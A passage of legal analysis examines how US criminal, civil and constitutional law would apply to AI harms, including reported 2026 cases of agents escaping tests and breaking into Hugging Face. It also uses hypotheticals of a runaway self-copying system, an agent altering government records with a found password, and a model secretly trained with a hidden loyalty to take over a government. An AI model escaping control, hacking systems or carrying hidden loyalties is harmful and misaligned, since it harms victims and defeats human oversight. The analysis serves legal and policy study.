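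"Damage" includes making data or a system unavailable, so locking people out counts. The ten-year and five-year maximum sentences require one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a threat to public safety, or damage to a computer that the government uses for national defence. Without a listed harm, the maximum is one year.

In every version of the hospital case, the man meant to enter the network. Recklessness under (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage, so being reckless about whether a break-in happens is not enough. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the main access offences to avoid punishing people who entered someone else's computer by mistake or through carelessness.

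### Access without authorization

The leading case on authorization is Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for his work. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or workplace policy can too.

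In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available data from a website was not access without authorization (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder?*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack was different because the agents used stolen credentials and unknown security flaws to reach private systems.

The Van Buren decision makes the Act less useful against officials. In THE OFFICIAL, the AI systems that removed voters from the electoral roll presumably had permission to edit it. They used that permission for an unlawful purpose, which is roughly what Van Buren did.

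### Who enters a computer when an agent does

On August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on how the Act applies to AI agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its website, tried to block it, and then sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but three Ninth Circuit judges lifted that order.

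The Ninth Circuit judges held that only a person can "access" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), however advanced the tool, and that the customer was that person here. Comet ran on the customer's own machine. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions but never communicated with Amazon's servers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), this mattered because the judges took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself. They also resolved doubts in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

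The ruling protects a developer whose agent works from a customer's computer much better than it protects OpenAI. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, set their task and ran them itself. If some person must have entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI is the obvious candidate, because the Act counts companies as persons. But that would establish only the guilty act. The judges also said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left other kinds of claim open.

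### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Most lawyers who have commented think the companies probably did not break the Act, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nobody appears to have instructed the agents to enter another network. He said that even if an agent intended to do so, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not base a charge on the Act as it now stands, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The department's charging policy supports this view, since it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

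Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on criminal law, think a prosecution is plausible. They argue that a company might be reckless under (a)(5)(B) if it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. They rely partly on United States v. Morris (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction.

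The Morris decision gives prosecutors only limited help here. The court upheld Morris's conviction because he intended his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test targets, and Anthropic's staff set their models hacking exercises that they believed were cut off from the internet. Intent to have a model break into a simulated company is different from the intent to enter real computers that Morris had.

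Cohen and colleagues also cite Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a civil case in which a judge let a car owner sue over a software update that had damaged his car. But the manufacturer had chosen to send that update, whereas no one at OpenAI chose to send anything to Hugging Face.

Wilful blindness might help with some of these cases. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) argues that a court could take a harsher view of an organisation that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents complete their tasks. The doctrine works well against someone who tells an agent to fetch a rival's customer list and avoids asking whether it has permission, because he meant the agent to get into the rival's files and avoided learning only whether that was authorised. It is weaker against a developer that never wanted its agent to enter anyone's computer, because the Act requires an intention to enter, not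 just knowledge.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that each new break-in also makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance. A jury may infer that a person intended something he knew was practically certain to happen. If an agent had broken out in nine of its last ten tests, a manager who ordered an eleventh without changing anything would have trouble denying that he intended another breakout.

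The harder case is a company that runs millions of tests knowing that a few will probably end in a break-in, but not which ones. A construction firm that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually fall to his death, and courts do not treat the firm as having intended the death. They might convict it of a crime of recklessness or negligence, but the Act has no offence of reckless or negligent break-in. For the same reason, the two written warnings in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM might prove that managers were reckless about damage without proving that they intended the system to enter anyone's computer.

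Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's algorithms as its employees would have courts make roughly that substitution, which they cannot do under present law. Australia has the same problem with the Medicare breach, because its basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

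### Investigations and charges

The FBI had not announced an investigation of any of the companies by September 24, 2026, according to Tucker. No federal criminal charge over the break-ins has been reported since.

The government has said it wants to use the Act against AI-assisted hacking. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Alston & Bird points out that the order does not create an offence or extend the Act.

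Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. On the known facts, that standard would exclude all four companies. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the department could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly. He told Tucker that if an agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to consider making an example of its developer.

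Politics and the scale of the harm could both affect whether prosecutors bring a case. Techdirt quotes a suggestion by the news site TechCrunch that prosecutors might be more willing to act if the agents had come from a Chinese company or had disrupted critical infrastructure. Neither fact would establish the missing intent, but either might persuade prosecutors to test a doubtful legal theory in court.

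### The builder's agent

In THE TRESPASSING AGENT, a builder asked an AI agent to find out why the government had not issued his permits, and it altered several hundred government records. Subsection (a)(5)(B) punishes anyone who enters a protected computer intentionally and without authorization, and recklessly damages it by doing so. A court would probably apply each part as follows:

- *Whoever.* The builder and the agent's developer are both persons under the Act. The agent is not.
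- *Accesses a protected computer.* A government database connected to the internet qualifies. Under Amazon v. Perplexity, the builder accessed it with the agent's help if the agent ran on his computer. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and connected to the database directly, he could argue that the developer did.
- *Without authorization.* Finding a password in an old file does not give anyone permission to use it. The gate was down.
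- *Intentionally.* The builder asked for an explanation. He did not know that the agent would log in to anything, so this element fails.
- *Recklessly causes damage.* Altering the records damaged them. The builder was reckless only if he knew of a serious risk that this would happen, and nothing suggests that he did.

The other charges fail for similar reasons. Subsection (a)(5)(C) does not require recklessness, but it still requires an intention to enter the database. So does (a)(3), which would apply only if the records were on a nonpublic federal computer, and most building permits come from a city or county. Under (a)(5)(A), the builder would have had to intend the damage. The case against the developer is weaker than the case against the builder, because the developer did not know that he or his permits existed.

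He could be guilty on slightly different facts. If he had told the agent to get into the database and approve his permits, he would be guilty under (a)(5)(A), and using an agent would not excuse him. If he had watched it try one password after another and let it continue, a jury could find that he had come to intend the entry.

An instruction to get the permits approved "whatever it takes" is harder to judge. Alston & Bird suggests that liability would depend on whether a break-in was foreseeable enough from a vague instruction. Foreseeability alone should not be enough, because careless people also fail to avoid foreseeable results. But it would be good evidence against a builder who had seen the same agent break into a database the week before.

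### The company head's order

The company head's intent is plain, so the main obstacle in the other cases does not arise. He might still have a defence to the offences that depend on unauthorized access, because the ministries bought his model, installed it and gave it access to their systems. He could argue, citing Van Buren, that the access was authorized and he merely used it for a bad purpose. Prosecutors would reply that the ministries had given access to the model they thought they were buying, and never to him.

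Prosecutors could avoid this argument by using (a)(5)(A), which requires that the damage be unauthorized, not the access. In United States v. Thomas (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a computer administrator who had deleted his employer's files before resigning. His job gave him full access to the system and sometimes required him to delete things, but the company had never permitted him to damage the system. In 2025 a jury in Ohio convicted Davis Lu, a software developer who had hidden code in his employer's network. When the company disabled his account, the code locked out thousands of other users. He received four years in prison.

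The company head did much the same to a government. He knowingly sent a command meant to lock officials out, stop payments and ground military aircraft. Prosecutors would not need to prove that he used force or had an accomplice, or produce a second witness. Each offence would carry up to ten years in prison, and a judge could order the sentences to run one after another. If he knew the shutdown might kill people and someone died, he could go to prison for life.

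The Act might also apply before he gave the order, because it punishes attempts as severely as completed offences. Federal courts convict people of an attempt if they intend a crime and take a substantial step towards it, a broader test than the German rule. Training the hidden loyalty into the model and delivering it to the armed forces could well be such a step. He would probably claim that he had planted the loyalty as a precaution and had never decided to use it. Prosecutors would then need evidence of his purpose, such as a written plan or a test in which he had the model lock out a mock ministry.

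## Civil suits after an AI system causes harm

Nobody seems to have intended the break-ins of 2026, which makes them hard to prosecute, but a civil claim often succeeds without proof of intent. The claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court cannot imprison anyone for the harm itself, but it can order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it does more damage.

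The person or organization harmed by an AI system may not want to sue. Hugging Face indicated that it would take no legal action over the July attack, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). States and nonprofit groups have sued instead.

### Negligence and foreseeability

A defendant is negligent if he owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes harm of a kind that the law compensates. The builder in THE TRESPASSING AGENT is probably not guilty of any crime, but a court might find that he was careless to give an agent free access to his old files without watching it. The government could then claim the cost of restoring its records. The agent's developer might also be liable if it knew that the agent tended to use any password it found, and sold the agent without a fix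 or a warning.

These claims usually require the general kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact course of events. A shopkeeper who leaves a trapdoor open is liable even to a customer who falls in because a dog startled her. A developer may still argue that its AI agent caused the harm in a way so strange that nobody could have predicted it.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should give this defence less weight because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems that people can understand and predict, and should bear the consequences of that choice. It proposes that courts recognise a duty of care for whole categories of case, but still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness caused the harm. The proposal covers only personal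 injury, so it would help the family of someone who died waiting for an ambulance, but not a tax office.

The two written warnings in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM might not prove recklessness, but they would be strong evidence of negligence. It could be harder to prove a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court barred businesses from suing in negligence over income they lost when a gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A shop that lost trade because the government stopped paying benefits would face the same rule.

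Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the claimant still has to prove every part of the claim.

### The suits filed in 2026

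Five sets of lawsuits ask courts to restrict how companies develop AI. All name OpenAI, and the nonprofits' suit also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The stages of the suits given below come mainly from Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court is reported to have made findings in any of the suits.

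| Claimant and filing date | Main legal basis | Main orders sought | Last reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, June 1 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent approval; no ChatGPT for minors | Request for a temporary order pending in mid-November |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), September 29 | California's hacking and unfair-competition laws | No unauthorised access to other people's computers | Filed; OpenAI denies liability |
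| Eight states, October | Consumer protection | Penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can align them with human values | Filed |
| Four nonprofits, November 12 | Unfair competition | No models more capable than each company's present best | No ruling or defence by November 13 |
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | An end to the alleged practices; penalties | Filed; no ruling reported |

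In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

The state claims that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing. If it did, the state can use the admission as evidence, but what the incidents would show depends on when they happened. Incidents before July would help show that the company should have expected the Hugging Face attack. Later incidents would not, but they would support the state's request for a court order by showing that the danger continued.

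OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state had singled the company out. He said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. California served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. Those records could be valuable to the public even if the state loses, unless the parties settle first.

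### Unfair business practices

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" allows a claimant to base a civil case on a breach of almost any other law. LASST, a legal nonprofit, relies on the state's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses another's computer or causes someone else to do so.

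LASST would still have to prove knowledge. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI system does not help much, because a company that denies knowledge is not blaming the AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST also has to show that it was entitled to sue, since it does not claim to have been hacked. A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports LASST's claim that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time countering an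 insurer's policy. The United States Supreme Court took a stricter view of federal cases in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), holding that a group cannot gain the right to sue simply by spending money. LASST filed in state court, where it has a better chance.

The four nonprofits have a harder case on the merits. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports their claim that building more capable systems violates California's policy of promoting safe AI development. But California's legislature has regulated frontier developers without forbidding them to build more capable models, and a judge may hesitate to infer a ban that the legislature did not enact.

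The penalties may also be small. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements as violations could produce a much larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, because the company had sent so many deceptive communications. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, but it may be hard to show how much the company made from a badly run test.

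### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as factory smoke that makes a whole town's air hard to breathe. A court can order the person responsible to end it or pay for the clean-up. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous.

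Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo Inc*, an appeals court declined in January 2026 to intervene early to stop a nuisance claim against PepsiCo, although business groups had argued that merely making and selling a lawful product should not be a nuisance.

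That objection is weaker in California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns how the company ran its own experiments. A better defence is that an attack on Hugging Face invaded one company's rights rather than the public's. The state answers that any internet-connected system could be attacked next, and NPR reports that its examples include power grids, hospitals and emergency infrastructure. A judge would have to decide whether a risk to those systems is enough when the agents have reached only some other systems.

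THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM would be an easier case. Emergency dispatch and the courts serve everyone, and the system disabled both. The developer no longer controls the copies, so it might be unable to obey an order to end the nuisance. The court could instead make the developer pay others to find and remove the copies.

### Florida's request to stop development

Florida's complaint against OpenAI has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state's attorney general also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Much of the case concerns harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, particularly children.

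On September 28, after OpenAI disclosed more break-ins, Florida asked the court to temporarily bar the company from developing new models without independent approval. Courts normally grant such an order only if the claimant would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Florida argues that a state enforcing its consumer protection statute only has to show that it is likely to win.

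Even if that is right, a court order has to address the wrong that was committed. Evidence that OpenAI misled parents would justify an order to stop misleading advertisements much more readily than an order to stop research. The state's evidence about escaped agents is more relevant to research, but it concerns events after the original complaint. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would work with Florida on rules for the whole industry.

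### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has not sued anyone over the break-ins. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News confirmed them with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena demands information and does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

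The FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone.

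The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order that governs the company's later conduct, and violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order. An order requiring a developer to isolate its tests and report escapes might therefore matter more than any penalty the agency could seek now.

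### Strict liability and Weil's proposal

Unlike negligence law, strict liability would let victims recover compensation even if the developer took reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful.

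Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should hold developers liable for harm caused by training and deploying advanced AI systems, even if they took reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so some risk remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. If the developer has to pay for any resulting harm, it has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have known to require.

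A court could reject strict liability on the ground that the harm came from carelessness. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical manufacturer after a leak from a railway tank car, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. California argues similarly in OpenAI's case that better oversight would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That argument helps the state prove fault, but it also suggests that negligence law is adequate. The nonprofits, who say that companies cannot control their systems at all, are closer to Weil's position.

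The requirement of physical harm is another difficulty. As with force in seditious conspiracy, locking officials out of their accounts might not be enough.

Some people object that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. A developer cannot charge for all the good its model does, such as a medical discovery that other companies copy, so making it pay for all the harm could stop projects that would benefit society overall. The government could subsidise beneficial projects instead of limiting developers' liability, but it would need to know which projects deserved the money. Strict liability in one country might also lead developers to move their work to another.

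### Harms larger than a company's assets

Even a perfect liability rule cannot make a company pay more than it owns. As an illustration, suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. Its shareholders would therefore lose money on a $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost.

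Weil proposes charging developers for the catastrophe in advance through punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have been a disaster, the court would add an amount for the disaster the developer had risked. Suppose the model in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and the same safeguard would prevent it. Compensation for the accident would add only $200 million to what the company expects to pay. Punitive damages of $100 billion would add another $20 billion. The company would then expect to pay about $30 billion without the safeguard, so spending $20 billion on the safeguard would save it money.

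This works only if smaller accidents are likely enough to come first. Even if the $1 billion accident cost the company everything it owned, a 20% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $200 billion, well short of $500 billion. A system that behaved well until it seized power, like the one in THE COMPANY HEAD, might cause no earlier accident for a court to punish.

Weil's proposal would also require changing the law on punitive damages. Most states require something worse than carelessness, and California requires malice, oppression or fraud. The Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Weil's best precedent is TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million for a loss of $19,000,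 partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay something for the risk before anyone is hurt, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it. Athrappully reports that, according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Supporters of Weil's approach might reply that if no insurer will accept a risk at any price, the public should not have to bear it without compensation.

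The United States compromised on nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act, which has required reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957 and caps what they owe. Operators now also share the cost of a large accident through a common fund. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims of a moderate disaster some compensation, but it would not solve the problem in the example for damage above the cap.

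### Claiming for a government's lost authority

If an AI system disabled a government's computers, the government could sue as their owner. A private citizen would have more trouble suing, because the Supreme Court held in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992) that a person who sues in federal court must have a concrete injury of their own, not just the interest everyone has in seeing the law followed. A woman whose disability payment never arrived would meet this requirement, but a neighbour who lost only the benefit of living under a working government probably would not.

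THE COMPANY HEAD adds another problem, because the lawyers who would sue for the national government now answer to him. American states have their own attorneys general and courts, so they could still sue him if he had taken over only the federal government. If he had taken over a foreign country, American courts would let the president decide who could sue in that country's name.

Measuring the loss is harder still. The government in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM could claim for damaged equipment and probably for rebuilding its records. It might not recover the cost of dispatching police and ambulances by hand. In City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway repay a city for evacuating residents after tank cars derailed, because taxpayers normally bear the cost of emergency services. Many states follow this rule, though a legislature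 can change it. Taxes that the government could not collect on time are mostly still owed, so it may have lost only the use of the money for a while.

None of these sums measures the loss of authority. A parliament that could not govern for a month might have a smaller repair bill than a supermarket chain hit by the same attack. The Supreme Court has been wary of putting a dollar value on such losses, and held in Memphis Community School District v. Stachura (1986) that juries could not award damages for the abstract importance of a constitutional right.

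Borrowing from environmental law, a legislature could make an AI developer pay to restore a government's functions. After an oil spill, the federal government can claim the cost of restoring a damaged habitat and compensation for its lost use in the meantime, even though the habitat has no market price. A similar statute could cover emergency staff, replacement systems and new elections if the old electoral roll was unusable.

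A civil suit would not help THE DEPENDENT AGENCY. The vendor did what its contracts required, so the agency has no grounds to sue, and it agreed to bear the cost of rebuilding its lost expertise. Its best protection would have been a contract term requiring the vendor to follow changes in the law and hand over working systems on demand.

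## Constitutional law, private companies and officials

Most of the United States Constitution limits what governments may do, so a company can gain great power over public life without violating it, even though the Constitution is "the supreme Law of the Land". The Constitution does limit officials, but those limits have always depended on other people to make them work.

### What the Supremacy Clause does

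The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution tells judges what to do when laws conflict. If a state permitted something that Congress had banned, a judge would have to disregard the state's law. A company's models and data centres are not laws, so they cannot create such a conflict. Even if the company's terms of service provided that its systems would ignore court orders, a judge would refuse to apply those terms.

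The clause does not make anything a crime. In United States v. Hudson and Goodwin (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can punish only what Congress has made criminal. The Constitution defines just one crime, treason.

Private parties cannot sue under the clause either. Companies that cared for disabled people in Idaho argued that the state's Medicaid programme paid them less than federal law required. They won in the lower courts but lost 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2015 (*Armstrong v. Exceptional Child*). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the clause is "silent regarding who may enforce federal laws in court", as Marcia Coyle reported. The companies had also relied on judges' traditional power to order officials to stop breaking the law, but the majority rejected that argument because the power has limits, according to the National Law Review. Congress had already provided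 another remedy by letting the federal government withhold Medicaid money from the state.

A citizen who sued a developer just for becoming too powerful would have a weaker case than the Idaho companies, which could at least name a federal statute that the state had allegedly broken.

### When a company counts as the government

Constitutional rights generally apply only to state action, which is conduct that counts as the government's own. For example, a city may not eject someone from a park for criticising the mayor, but a café may eject a customer for the same remark. The main exception is the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery by private parties as well as by the government.

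A company can sometimes act as the state. In Marsh v. Alabama (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a whole town near Mobile and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on the pavement and refused to leave. The Supreme Court overturned her trespass conviction because the town worked like any other and its residents needed the same freedom of speech.

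The Court has since kept this rule narrow. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), New York City had chosen a nonprofit to run its public cable television channels. The nonprofit suspended two people who had made a film criticising it, and they sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* explains that a company becomes a state actor in this way only if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, and that very few functions qualify. A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). The four dissenters thought the nonprofit had "stepped into the City's shoes", as quoted by Constitutional Law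 Reporter (2019).

The majority said that running elections, for example, qualifies, but that supplying electricity and administering insurance payments do not. In Flagg Bros. v. Brooks (1978), the Court had left open whether police and fire protection and tax collection qualify. AI systems might well take over these functions.

A company can also become a state actor if the government compels its conduct, acts jointly with it or gives it official power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) cites the case of a guard at a private amusement park in Maryland who enforced its ban on Black visitors. The county had made him a deputy sheriff, so he was using the state's power even though the park paid him.

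A developer does not become a state actor by selling a model to a ministry, although the Constitution still applies to what the ministry does with the model. A developer that ran an election would be a state actor, and a developer whose drones patrolled a city with full powers of arrest probably would be too. A developer that ran emergency dispatch is harder to classify. Being a state actor would require these companies to respect people's rights while using their power, but not to give it up.

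Victims might get no money from a company that violated their constitutional rights while working for the federal government. In Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko (2001), a federal prisoner with a heart condition had a heart attack after staff at a privately run halfway house made him climb the stairs. The Supreme Court refused to let him seek damages from the company under the Constitution, though he could have sued it for negligence.

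The company head would be harder to treat as a state actor than a contractor would. In Lindke, which concerned a city manager who blocked a critic on Facebook, the Court wrote that "[t]o misuse power, one must possess it in the first place". No government gave the company head authority to lock out its officials. A judge could find that he was a state actor once he was performing exclusive public functions, such as running the police and issuing decrees, but by then he would already have taken power.

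In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that constitutional principles should apply beyond state action. Anthropic, a private company, trains its models to follow a "constitution" whose contents it chose itself. Abiri would have citizens write such a document through hearings and assemblies, and would require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model in the country on it, whether a government or a company uses the model. This might make the rules more legitimate, but it would not reveal why a model made a particular decision, a limit Abiri acknowledges in Anthropic's version. Nor would it stop a developer from secretly training a model to have a different loyalty.

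South Africa's Bill of Rights already binds private people and companies where the nature of the right makes that suitable.

### Handing public power to a private company

American law also limits how much power a government can give away. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, objecting that they would be regulating their own competitors. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a new law under which coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

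The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little supervision may be enough. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit forecasts the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set the charge, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. Opponents said the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the nonprofit's forecasts could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It noted that an agency might have few objections because the two sides had already settled their differences informally, or because the private body's task was so narrow.

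THE DEPENDENT AGENCY would probably pass this test for most of its ten years, because an official who signs a thousand benefit decisions without reading them has still approved them. Kolt notes that the United States Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use AI to write regulations. This doctrine would not prevent that if officials adopted the text.

The FCC could revise the nonprofit's figures, anyone unhappy with the nonprofit's decisions could ask the FCC to review them afresh, and the nonprofit had to ask for guidance when a rule was unclear. In the last stage, by contrast, THE DEPENDENT AGENCY cannot reverse a decision, and its vendor chooses whether a new statute takes effect. The Court said that it does not matter how often an agency says no, but it was describing an agency that had the power to do so. The vendor might answer that its software is only a tool, like a calculator,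 but the agency cannot change the software's settings.

If the agency is federal, the Appointments Clause offers another argument. The president must nominate the most senior officers and the Senate must confirm them, while Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. Under Buckley v. Valeo (1976) and Lucia v. SEC (2018), an officer is someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. The vendor has not been appointed to any office, and software cannot be. In Lucia, the Court ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed official. The agency would struggle to provide thousands of new hearings because it has let go of the employees who knew how to make the decisions. In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Court dealt with a similar defect by giving a Senate-confirmed official the power to review decisions,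 but that remedy helps only if the official can understand the decisions under review.

People who receive benefits have a more reliable claim, because the agency is part of the government. Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) entitles them to a hearing before an agency cuts off their welfare payments. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a similar claim against their school district, which had evaluated their work with a vendor's secret algorithm whose scores they could not verify. Such cases can force an agency to explain individual decisions, but they do not require it to rebuild its own expertise.

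Article IV makes a broader promise, that the United States shall guarantee every state "a Republican Form of Government". Judges rarely enforce it. In Luther v. Borden (1849), after two rival governments had claimed to rule Rhode Island, the Supreme Court left Congress and the president to decide which was lawful. It warned that declaring the existing government illegal could invalidate its taxes, its salaries and its courts' judgments. In Pacific States Telephone v. Oregon (1912), the Court also refused to decide whether a state stops being republican when its voters make laws directly.

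The Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government covers only the states. A state with an agency that depended on an AI system would still have elections and a legislature, so judges would almost certainly leave it to Congress to decide whether the state's government was still republican. Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to keep control of their AI systems.

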